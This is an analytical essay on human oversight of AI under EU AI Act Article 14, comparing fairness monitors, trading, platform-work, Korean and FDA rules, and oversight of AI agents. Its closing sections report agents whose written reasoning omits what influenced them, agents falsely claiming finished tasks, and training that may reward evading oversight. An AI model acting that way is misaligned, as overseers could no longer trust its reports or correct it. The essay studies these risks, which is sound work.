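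This tool combines the two kinds of insight. It checks every output automatically, but it gives Unica a counterfactual about a single applicant. It doesn't look for unfairness to groups or unfairness that enters through the input data. It would probably have missed the carers' problem in the CV-screening example, because two applicants with the same unexplained gap would have received the same score.

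Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that the monitor may run out of time before it finds an unfair comparison, and that an overseer might then mistake the absence of an alert for proof of fairness. They add that how to choose a suitable contract is still an open research problem. They expect the monitor to improve an overseer's awareness of the situation but call for studies to test this. They also argue that the law requires such tools where nothing else would make oversight effective. Results from those studies would strengthen this argument.

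Other monitors follow groups over time. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets a user write a rule, such as a maximum difference between two groups' approval rates. The software keeps calculating the difference, plots it and marks each violation with a red bar. Baumeister and colleagues tried it on the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions from December 2025. Automated systems handled over 90 per cent of the Italian and English cases throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80 per cent but came close to 100 per cent at weekends.

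The choice of measure affects how early a monitor can give a warning. Another demonstration uses data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. To compare error rates between Black and white defendants, the monitor needs data on who reoffended within two years, so an alert about a decision would come two years after it. Lenders face a similar delay in comparing error rates. A monitor can compare approval rates immediately, but a difference in those rates may have a legitimate cause.

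*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports experiments in which early alerts significantly reduced the number of decisions that an unfair system made. This benefit depends on someone seeing the alert, believing it and stopping the system. Neither FairMon nor the individual fairness monitor comes with an experiment on whether people do this.

Older research gives reasons to doubt that people can watch reliably for rare errors over long periods. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. An overseer who watches a dashboard for rare faults has a similar task, which is a good reason to have software watch and alert the person.

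But people also learn to ignore alerts. In a 2006 review of hospital prescribing systems, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been correct, since clinicians should dismiss an alert about a harmless drug combination. But clinicians who get used to dismissing alerts may miss a real one. Both findings come from other kinds of work, so they show that overseers of AI are likely to have these problems, but not how large the problems would be.

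Alerts could also make people more willing to overrule an AI without making them better at telling when it is wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a second opinion that disagreed with an AI's advice relied on the AI less, whether or not it was right. If fairness alerts worked the same way, Unica might correct the error in Alexa's case but also begin to overrule sound scores.

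### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares the errors caught by overseers who get explanations with those caught by overseers who get a monitoring display, so they can't show which works better. The arithmetic in the carers' example shows that a weekly count contains information that single files lack, but not that a busy recruiter would look at the count and hold back the rejections.

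A fair comparison would need four groups: one with neither aid, one with explanations, one with a monitoring display and one with both. The test cases would need to include mistakes visible in a single file, which favour explanations, and shifts across many files, which favour the display. The group with both aids would be the most relevant to Article 14, because the article requires both abilities and the overseer must divide limited attention between them.

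### Does an oversight duty legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, who studied government policies on human oversight, drew a harsher conclusion from the evidence available in 2022. Wilson and colleagues quote his argument that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If the assumption is false, oversight rules fail and also "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", because an agency can adopt a bad system, appoint someone to watch it and blame that person when it causes harm.

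How serious this is depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. If it would have used the system anyway, a weak overseer might still catch a few errors. But if the promise of oversight persuaded a court or parliament to permit the system, the rule has made things worse. The JRC experiment gives Green some support, since professionals who had been told about a system's bias let it influence their choices.

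But oversight has worked in at least one demanding setting. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection, where staff decide which reports of possible harm to investigate. Staff who used an algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than staff working alone, and smaller ones than the algorithm would have produced alone. The results for the algorithm alone are estimates, while the other two arrangements were observed directly. The experiment measured the combination of person and algorithm, so it doesn't show which information on the screen made the difference.

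This is enough to reject the strongest version of Green's claim, that people can't oversee algorithms. It doesn't answer the more practical objection that having an overseer proves nothing about a particular system. The best reply to that objection is to design the overseer's task and then test it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* shows what such a design could look like for a company that uses AI to assess video interviews. One group of overseers checks individual recordings in real time for poor sound, transcription errors and accents that the system may handle badly. A second group tracks how suitability ratings for different groups of applicants change over time. A third decides whether the problems the other two report are matters of fairness. Each group has information that suits its task and someone to report to. This is a plan, so a company would still have to find out whether its staff can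 carry it out.

Green would probably agree with that last step. Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. The disagreement is then mostly about who bears the burden of proof. Under the AI Act, a provider could argue that its design enables oversight because it includes the required functions, whereas Green would first want to see overseers use them successfully.

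Planting errors, as AESIA and the EDPS recommend, could supply some of this evidence if the company also counts how many correct outputs its overseers reject. Without that count, the company could pass the test by telling overseers to be more suspicious while it runs.

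## How do other laws divide explanation from monitoring?

Some laws and guidance are more specific than the AI Act about what a person must be able to see. EU rules on algorithmic trading require staff to watch a system's behaviour live, while US guidance on clinical software focuses on whether a doctor can check the basis of a single recommendation. The EU's directive on platform work and South Korea's AI Basic Act require both explanation and human supervision.

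### Live monitoring in algorithmic trading

Investment firms use algorithms to decide the timing, price and size of their orders on exchanges. Article 16 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to monitor all of this activity in real time whenever it is sending orders. Staff must look for signs of "disorderly trading", including across several markets or products. The duty still applies, and ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, treats it as binding. The briefing adds that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, so Article 14 doesn't apply.

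The trader in charge of the algorithm must do the monitoring, and so must either the firm's risk management function or an independent risk control function. The risk control function can be an outside company, but it must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. The second monitor is presumably required because a trader whose bonus depends on an algorithm may be slow to stop it.

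The monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. This limit doesn't apply to staff, who must respond "in a timely manner". The firm also needs a process for acting as soon as possible, including withdrawing from the market in an orderly way.

Article 16 doesn't require anyone to explain an order. Under Article 2, compliance staff need "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms work. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects its decisions. But such an explanation concerns how the system works in general. A risk manager can stop an algorithm that is flooding the market with orders without finding out why it placed any particular one.

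### Limits and the power to cancel

A person responding to an alert would be too slow on their own. Suppose an algorithm normally sends 200 orders a minute, and a fault makes it send 6,000, or 100 a second. Even if the alert arrives on time, 500 orders may already have gone out, and more will follow while the trader reads it.

Other articles of the European Commission's regulation therefore require automatic limits. Under Article 15, a firm must cap the value and volume of orders and the number of messages it sends, and it must block orders outside a set price range. If a share trades at €50 and the firm allows a deviation of 5 per cent, its software blocks an order to buy at €53 without anyone having to notice it. The system must also switch itself off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

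Article 12 also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client behind each order, so staff can trace problems. Article 3 requires risk and compliance staff to have the skills to follow up on alerts and enough authority to challenge the people running the algorithms.

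All of this works because a firm knows the price and size of its orders immediately, and software can compare them with a limit without judging whether the trade was wise. The regulation doesn't set the limits, and ESMA leaves them to each firm, which should consider its risk tolerance and the market it trades in. The firm must set a limit that a trader can't override alone, which ESMA calls a hard block. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. The trader can dismiss the warning, ideally only after an active step such as entering the order again.

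Firms don't always follow good practice, even when limits are clear. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national authorities reviewed how firms control orders before sending them. Most firms had such controls, but their methods often differed and were "not always robust".

### Two separate duties for platform work

Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, covers oversight of these systems in Article 10 and explanations of individual decisions in Article 11.

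Article 10 requires platforms to oversee how automated decisions affect the people who work through them, including decisions that a system only supports. Platforms must evaluate these effects regularly, and at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If a platform finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, it must take the steps necessary to prevent such decisions in future. This can mean changing the system or no longer using it.

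The platform must employ enough overseers and ensure they have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. It can't dismiss or discipline them for doing this work. The AI Act's articles on oversight don't include this protection, although the EDPS recommends something similar.

A fault can affect many people in the two years the directive allows between evaluations. If the employer in the recruitment example had taken that long to find its fault, 1,664 carers would have lost a recommendation, at 16 a week. The general duty to "oversee" might require a platform to act sooner, but the directive sets no shorter interval.

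Article 11 of the EU Platform Work Directive gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. This right is broader than the GDPR right, which covers only decisions made solely by automated means. The platform must name a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account.

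A worker can ask for a review of a decision, and the platform has two weeks to reply. But if the decision infringes the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting it. If a courier asks for a review ten days after a suspension, the platform could reply on time and still miss the deadline for correcting the decision.

The directive also connects the individual case with the system. When a decision infringes a worker's rights, Article 11 requires the platform both to correct it and to prevent similar decisions. Suppose an explanation reveals that a courier was unlawfully suspended because the app counted sick days as refusals to work. The platform would have to change how the app counts sick days as well as restore the courier's account. Under such a rule, the bank in the earlier example, which corrected each contested refusal separately, would have had to look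 for the common cause.

### Few countries met the deadline

A directive generally doesn't bind companies until member states write it into national law. The deadline for this one was 2 December 2026, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which draws on reporting by EUobserver. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, which the directive treats separately from algorithms.

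Germany was one of eight states that had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The Commission can now open infringement proceedings against late states, which can end in fines from the EU's Court of Justice. For now, a courier in Berlin generally can't use Article 11 against a platform and has to rely on the GDPR or existing German law.

There is therefore hardly any experience with Article 10. Even in the four states that were on time, a platform that takes the full two years might not complete its first required evaluation until the end of 2028.

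### South Korea's explanation plans

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The strictest duties for everyday uses apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and assessing loans.

According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, a company that offers such a system must give a "meaningful explanation" of the system's results, the main criteria and principles behind them, and a summary of the training data. The company must also have a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. Another law firm, Shin & Kim, describes the first duty as establishing and implementing an explanation plan. The difference could matter to a rejected applicant, because a company might have a sound plan and still give that applicant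 a vague explanation.

The Act offers "scant detail" on the scope of its obligations, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, and much therefore depends on the rules beneath it. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four levels: the Act, a decree that implements its duties, ministerial notices that specify what companies must document and how they should manage risks, and non-binding guidelines that supply checklists and examples. The guidelines for companies with high-impact AI appeared on the day the Act took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

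The explanation duty, as Cooley describes it, lists what a company must explain. The supervision duty is much less specific, since a live dashboard and a monthly review could both count as a mechanism for supervision. In this respect, the supervision duty is closer to the AI Act than to the trading rules.

Shin & Kim report that companies in South Korea must post the key elements of their explanation plans on a website or at their premises, along with the names and contact details of the people who supervise the system, though they can leave out trade secrets. They must also keep records of their safety measures for five years, and the authorities can order them to correct failures. Publishing a name gives a rejected applicant someone to contact, but it also makes that supervisor the obvious person to blame, even if the company has given them little information or power.

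### Clinical software that a doctor can check

In the United States, an explanation can determine whether a regulator oversees clinical software at all. A 2016 law excludes some clinical software from the definition of a medical device. One of the four criteria for exclusion is that the software must enable a health professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how developers can meet this criterion. The current version is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued earlier that month.

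The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended patients, identify the data it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. For each recommendation, the software should also show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and any unknowns, such as missing or corrupted data. In one example, software lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure. It shows how the patient's data match the criteria in the clinical guidelines and whether the medical record lacks any expected information.

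The doctor can check both the guidelines and the patient's data, and explanations that users can check in this way have worked best in experiments. The guidance also says that developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation, and it warns against overloading users with information.

The FDA doesn't accept explanation as a safeguard when a decision is urgent. A doctor is then unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and the FDA considers automation bias stronger under time pressure. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*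 (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

The main weakness of the approach is that none of the four criteria requires anyone to monitor the software's performance across patients. A doctor can use the description of past tests to judge what to expect, but not to find out whether the software has since become less accurate for older women.

The exemption also lets explanation replace oversight by the regulator. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk system stays in that class even if a person is added to approve its outputs. The American approach is easier to defend when a doctor has time to compare the recommendation with a published guideline. It would work poorly for credit scores, because a loan officer has no such guideline for deciding who will repay.

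### The four rules compared

The four questions used earlier to classify duties show how differently these rules work.

| Rule | What it shows | To whom | When | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading rules, Article 16 | Behaviour over time | The trader and a risk function | Live, with alerts within five seconds | The monitoring staff, who must start remedial action |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | The effects of decisions over time | The platform's overseers, and workers' representatives | During use, with an evaluation at least every two years | The platform, which may have to change or stop the system |
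| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | One decision | The worker | Without undue delay; for serious decisions, by the day they take effect | The platform, which must answer a review request and correct a breach |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Results, criteria and training data; the content of supervision is open | Probably users, with key points of the plan public | Plan published in advance; no clear timing for supervision | The company and its named supervisors |
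| US clinical software guidance | One recommendation and its basis | The health professional | Before the clinical decision | The health professional |

Neither the EU trading rules nor the US guidance relies on a person to study an explanation when there is no time to do so. The US rules continue to regulate software for urgent clinical decisions as a device, and the EU requires automatic trading limits that work before a person can react.

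### What could work for hiring and credit?

The five-second alert would be of little use to an employer that sends out rejections once a week. Hiring and credit also lack an equivalent of the market price that would let software recognise a wrong decision immediately.

The trading regulation's rule on market manipulation is a better model. Manipulation is often visible only in a pattern of orders, and someone has to judge whether the pattern has an innocent explanation. Under Article 13 of the European Commission's regulation, a firm must have software that examines all its orders, can replay past activity, and produces alerts by the start of the next trading day (or by the end of that day if people do part of the work). Staff then check suspicious activity against other trades. At least once a year, the firm must review whether the software still keeps false alarms and missed cases to a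 minimum.

An employer could do much the same with its weekly count of recommendations, and adjust the alert thresholds each year based on what its investigations found. This would help keep false alerts down, a task the AI Act leaves to the employer and the provider.

ESMA's advice on split orders would also transfer well. Trading firms often divide a large order into many small ones, and ESMA does not consider it enough to limit only the small ones, because together they may exceed what the firm would allow. The carers' rejections likewise looked wrong only in total. ESMA also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested, which could easily happen to a credit model that a bank recalibrates every month.

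An employer can limit how much a system does unsupervised even without defining what counts as an error. A trading system has to switch itself off after a set number of repetitions. An employer could likewise let its software send 500 rejections, then hold the rest until a named person has looked at the figures for each group. This would delay some answers, but it would limit how many applicants a hidden fault could harm before anyone looked.

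The power to cancel works best on rejections that the employer hasn't sent. Once the employer has sent one, cancelling it can reopen the application only if the job is still vacant. A bank can correct a rejection more easily because it can usually offer a loan later, although by then the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy.

Hard blocks would be riskier. If software stopped every batch in which one group's recommendation rate was too low, a recruiter might add applicants from that group just to get the batch through. EU equality law restricts quotas of this kind. A soft block would suit hiring better because it would leave the result to the recruiter, while requiring them to investigate and record any decision to continue.

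The employer's incentives are probably the greatest obstacle. A trading firm that sets its limits too loosely can lose its own money within minutes, whereas an employer that overlooks qualified carers loses much less and may never find out, so letting each organisation choose its own thresholds is riskier in hiring than in trading. A regulator would have to set minimum requirements or inspect the thresholds organisations choose.

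Independent monitors could help. An employer could give someone outside the recruitment team the power to hold a batch, and a small company could hire an outside firm, as the trading rules allow. The Platform Work Directive goes further by involving workers' representatives. But rejected applicants and refused borrowers usually have no representatives, and an employer's current staff may not share their interests. Equality bodies or consumer organisations could take on the role if they had funding and access to the data.

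Article 9 of the directive requires platforms to give their own applicants certain information before recruitment begins. They must describe the automated systems they will use, the main factors those systems consider and how much each factor counts. This information would help an applicant prepare, but it wouldn't reveal a fault that arises later.

The FDA's advice on missing data might have helped directly in the carers' case. After the form changed, the note "explanation of career break: not received" would have shown the recruiter that information was missing, which the accurate list of reasons did not show. If the employer had also counted these notes, it would have seen their number jump in the week it changed the form.

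Such a note helps only if the recruiter has time to follow it up. The US guidance excludes urgent decisions for this reason, but the exclusion depends on the urgency of the task, not the user's workload. A recruiter with sixty files to finish by Friday may have as little time for each one as a doctor in an emergency, even though no single file is urgent. A version of the rule for hiring would also have to set a realistic caseload.

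## Can the duties be met when the system is an AI agent?

Most of the systems discussed so far produce a score or a recommendation for a person to act on. An AI agent takes the actions itself, using other software. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, people use the term inconsistently but broadly agree that an agent takes in information from its environment and performs actions that may affect that environment.

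Suppose an employer connects an agent to its recruitment email account and candidate database. The agent reads each application, ranks the candidate, emails an invitation or a rejection, and updates the candidate's record. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an April 2026 analysis of what agent providers must do, describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejections, and classes them as high-risk.

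### Which agents do the high-risk rules cover?

The AI Act doesn't mention agents. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reported that the Commission's first statements left some doubt about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. The Commission has since said that the Act's definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", as quoted in *Agents and the EU Act*, a guide by the security company Netskope.

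A provider might still try to escape the high-risk class by splitting the agent up. One model would read the CVs, another would rank them and a third would write the emails, and the provider would argue that none of them decides anything. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification would block this by treating several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. The draft expressly applies this principle to agents that work through linked actions. A module that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption. A part stays outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into the assessment of individual cases. Software that books interview rooms would probably stay outside, but software that summarises CVs for the ranking model would not.

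General-purpose agents are harder to classify. An office assistant that can open files and send emails can also sort job applicants, even if it wasn't built for that. Under the European Commission's draft, such a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly when those uses are feasible and foreseeable. An assistant could therefore count as high-risk because its provider said nothing about recruitment. This is a very broad reading, since almost any capable assistant can sort CVs. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, it leaves providers to either restrict the agent's purpose, both in the contract and technically, or design the agent for the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger.

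If the provider clearly excludes recruitment and the employer uses the agent for it anyway, Article 25 can make the employer the system's provider, even though it may not know how the system works internally. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. It planned to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

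### What is left to interpret or stop?

A rejection by the recruitment agent might involve five actions: opening the CV, looking up the job requirements, ranking the applicant, sending the email and closing the record. A mistake could occur in any of them. For example, if the agent looked up the requirements for a different vacancy, an explanation of the rank alone might still look sound.

The agent also works faster than anyone can follow. If it handles 300 applications overnight, it performs about 1,500 actions. At 30 seconds per action, a recruiter would need twelve and a half hours to check them, and the candidates would have received their emails before the recruiter arrived.

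The points on interpretation and override in Article 14(4) refer to the system's "output". According to Netskope's guide, the Commission had avoided saying whether an agent's actions are outputs. The rejection email in this example probably is one, because the Act lists content and decisions as examples of outputs, and the email is both. The question matters less for monitoring and stopping the system, since points (a) and (e) refer to its operation.

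*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the more serious criticism that Article 14(4) naively assumes people can follow an agent's relevant behaviour in real time, and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Nobody can reverse a sent email, for example. But a provider can make the agent wait before sending one, so part of the problem depends on design.

### Holding an action while the rest continues

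*AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests that agents may need three kinds of oversight: review of past actions, intervention while an action is under way, and continuous monitoring of the system as a whole. The draft European standard on human oversight has three similar categories.

The kind of oversight an action needs depends largely on whether someone can undo it. A recruiter can correct an agent's overnight ranking mistake in the morning, but if the agent sends a rejection, the candidate may accept another job before anyone notices the mistake. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that retrospective review isn't enough when the provider's risk assessment finds that an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system then needs real-time controls, such as a confirmation prompt before high-impact actions and limits on the agent's autonomy that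 the deployer can adjust.

Confirmation prompts can create a bottleneck, which gives an employer a reason to switch them off. The paper therefore proposes software that traces which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval. It suspends only those and lets the agent continue with the rest. Once a person has decided, the software checks the suspended actions against current data before running them. With two candidates, Ana and Ben, this could work as follows:

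| Planned action | Does it depend on the held email? | What happens overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Email Ana a rejection | This is the held action | Waits for a recruiter |
| Close Ana's record | Yes | Waits |
| Read and rank Ben's application | No | Continues |
| Offer Ben the last interview slot | Only because Ana might need the slot | May continue by mistake |

The last row shows a weakness in the proposal. The proposal suspends actions that use data from the held action, but Ben's invitation doesn't use any data from Ana's email, so it still goes out. Unless the provider has recorded in the software that candidates compete for slots, a recruiter who overrules Ana's rejection in the morning may have no interview slot left to offer her.

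The paper also proposes adjusting oversight to the individual case. A credit score near the cut-off, for example, would need closer attention than one far from it. This would direct a person's time to doubtful cases but miss errors that the system makes with confidence. The paper acknowledges that no existing software provides such case-by-case control.

Its advice on where to put the controls is more immediately useful. An instruction such as "never send a rejection without approval" is only text, and the model may not follow it. Training may even have rewarded the model for evading oversight. The employer would do better to give the agent no way to send rejections. The agent could queue a draft, which separate mail software would send only after a recruiter approved it.

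### An agent that changes during use

Some agents keep notes between sessions, so their behaviour can change without any update from the provider. Suppose recruiters reject several candidates with career breaks, and the agent records that the company prefers unbroken employment. It may then rank later candidates differently, although the model and its instructions have not changed.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends saving versions of the agent's memory, tools and policies at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with what the provider originally assessed, and reassessing it when the difference passes a threshold. Without such records, the provider can't tell a real change from the ordinary variation in a model's answers. The paper concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts.

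This conclusion is persuasive for Article 14(4)(a), because an overseer can't detect "unexpected performance" without a record of what to expect. It doesn't rule out agents with memory, since a provider can record and test what the memory does. It also wouldn't keep any agent off the market before the high-risk duties apply.

### Oversight before the agent starts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that it isn't enough to hold actions for approval or review them afterwards. Approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while a review of patterns comes after the harm. In their example, an agent manages a research group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice.

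They therefore propose that a person also exercise oversight in advance by writing a "normative agenda" for the agent. It has four kinds of content, which for the recruitment agent might include:

- **Purposes:** find qualified candidates for the vacancy, and put fair treatment before speed when the two conflict.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** read applications and send invitations, but don't send rejections or open medical documents.
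- **Considerations:** a career break is not in itself a reason for a lower rank.
- **Escalation triggers:** hand over to a recruiter if a candidate mentions a disability, or if a group's invitation rate falls below its usual range.

The agent works under this agenda, and the person then inspects what it did and revises the agenda. The inspection can also reveal commitments that nobody had thought to write down. For example, the research leader might realise only after seeing the week's refusals that students should have had priority.

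For this to work, the system must meet three conditions. It must be able to represent reasons and exceptions, not only fixed rules ("articulability"). People must be able to compare the agent's conduct with the agenda across many actions ("inspectability"). Revisions must take effect reliably and soon enough to matter ("modifiability"). Baum and colleagues match these conditions to the abilities in Article 14(4), but some matches are better than others.

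| Point of Article 14(4) | Proposed match | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Inspectability | Well, because both concern behaviour across many actions |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | None given | The employer would need another measure |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Articulability | Only partly |
| (d) and (e) Override or stop the system | Modifiability, together with technical barriers and alerts | Well, if the barriers work in time |

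The agenda only partly matches point (c) because it shows what the agent was supposed to take into account, not what it did. A recruiter could know that career breaks shouldn't count and still not know whether one had counted against Ana. The barriers and alerts contribute most to meeting points (d) and (e), because revising the agenda changes what the agent does next but can't recall an email it has already sent.

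### Who would have to write the agenda?

Baum and colleagues assume that the deployer would usually write the agenda, because Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent overseers and take measures to use the system as instructed. The provider would still have to build a system that can follow an agenda and let people inspect the results. The provider might also supply a default agenda, which would help a small employer that has never written one.

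They leave open whether a deployer that writes an agenda might substantially modify the system and so become its provider under Article 25. It would be odd if a deployer took on a provider's duties by instructing its agent more carefully. A provider could reduce this risk by listing the agenda in its original assessment as a setting it expects deployers to change, since a change planned there is not a substantial modification.

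Baum and colleagues limit their proposal to one person who supervises one or more agents, which is a narrower scope than its fit with Article 14 suggests. They say it needs further work before it can cover an institution as the responsible party, and most deployers of high-risk systems are institutions. An employer could name a recruitment manager as the responsible person, but the agenda would also contain decisions by lawyers, directors and the works council that the manager can't change.

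They also warn that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. They think the evidence suggests that current agents don't yet meet the three conditions in any demanding sense, and that deployers should wait until agents do. This is a moral conclusion. They leave it to be decided case by case whether using such an agent would also breach Article 14.

### Can the records show that someone could have intervened?

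An agent's log can be a complete record of its actions and still lack the information an authority would need to answer a question about oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test: a record is sufficient for a factual question only if someone can work out the answer from its contents. For questions about particular events, the record must identify the legally relevant type of event, such as sending protected data, and contain the relationship the answer depends on, such as who had authority at that moment.

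Suppose an authority asks whether anyone could have stopped Ana's rejection. The employer might have either of these records:

| | Basic log | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Email sent to candidate 4417 | Rejection sent to candidate 4417 |
| Time | 02:14 | Proposed at 18:30, sent at 02:14 |
| Permission | Allowed | Allowed unless a recruiter objects |
| Person with authority | Not recorded | Recruiter on duty until 22:00, able to hold rejections |
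| Notice | Not recorded | Recruiter alerted at 18:31 and opened the file at 19:05 |

The fuller record shows that a recruiter with the necessary authority had almost three and a half hours to act. The basic log might arouse suspicion, because few recruiters work at 02:14, but it doesn't show whether someone had reviewed the rejections the evening before or nobody knew about them. Janssen argues that a log like this may satisfy Article 12 on record-keeping without supporting a finding that effective oversight under Article 14 was possible.

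The argument is sound but limited. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act requires a particular format and acknowledges that even a detailed record can be false. The test also excludes questions about fairness and explainability, because they don't concern single events. The fuller record would therefore show that a recruiter could have saved Ana's application, but not that the agent was rejecting too many people like her.

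An authority can also use other evidence, such as staff rotas and the recruiter's mailbox. That might be enough for one disputed rejection, but it would be slow and unreliable for thousands. Janssen has planned an experiment, which has no results yet, in which three groups of experts answer the same questions from a basic log, from a log that shows how events are connected, or from a record that also labels the events by legal category. If experts did equally well with the basic log, Janssen's criterion would be wrong or trivial for these cases.

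*AI Agents Under EU Law* goes further than Janssen, arguing that to show oversight took place and wasn't merely designed, a provider needs continuous records of each proposed action, the person notified and what that person decided. Article 14 doesn't clearly require this much of providers, since it requires them to make oversight possible. But an employer with such records could much more easily show that its recruiters had done their job.

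### Does written reasoning count as an interpretation tool?

Many agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. The recruitment agent might write that Ana lacks a required licence and that it will therefore reject her. Article 14(4)(c) mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", and this wording does not exclude text the system itself produces. Such text also has an advantage over later explanations, because a recruiter who reads the plan in time can stop the email.

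Overseers must be able to interpret the output "correctly", but the text may omit what influenced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. Newer models may behave differently, but an overseer can't assume that a plausible account is complete. The agent could write about Ana's licence even if her career break had affected her rank more.

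An agent's reports about its own actions can be wrong too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed they hadn't. This kind of error is fairly easy to catch. If the agent reports sending twelve invitations, the employer can count them in the mail software.

Checking the agent's reasons takes more effort. The employer could remove the career break from Ana's application and run it again to see whether her rank changes. An agent's answers vary, so this would take several runs. If her rank does change, the written account left something out. A provider could run many such tests before release and report in the instructions how often the reasoning mentioned the factor that changed the result.

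The volume of written reasoning is also a problem. Baum and colleagues point out that even a million correct justifications are useless to an overseer if no human can read them. Written reasoning could count as one interpretation tool if the provider has tested it and warns overseers about its limits. It would be a poor choice as the only tool, because the overseer would be relying on the system's own account to find the system's mistakes.

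### Does the Act's wording already accommodate agents?

Some writers see less of a conflict between agents and Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* infers from the words "appropriate and proportionate" that a person doesn't have to approve every action in advance. Apart from the special rule for remote biometric identification, the kind of oversight required depends on the risk that remains after the provider's other safeguards.

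*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar case. It describes a person's logged approval or rejection of a proposed action as exactly the kind of oversight the Act envisages, but argues that sending every action to a reviewer would meet the wording of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. The research on ignored alerts supports that argument.

This is a good answer to the claim that agents and Article 14 are incompatible. The employer could let the agent read and rank applications overnight, hold all rejections until morning, and have a recruiter check the figures for each group before releasing the batch. The recruiter would also read the doubtful cases and a sample of the others. This would take much less than twelve and a half hours, and a person would have the chance to stop any rejection before it was sent.

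But Article 14 also requires more oversight of more autonomous systems, so a provider can't use the agent's independence to justify less. Suppose an agent is commercially attractive only if it sends rejections within seconds, and its provider can't show that limits set in advance keep the remaining risk acceptable. The wording then gives the provider no right to sell the agent without a hold, so the provider would have to slow it down or remove its power to reject people.
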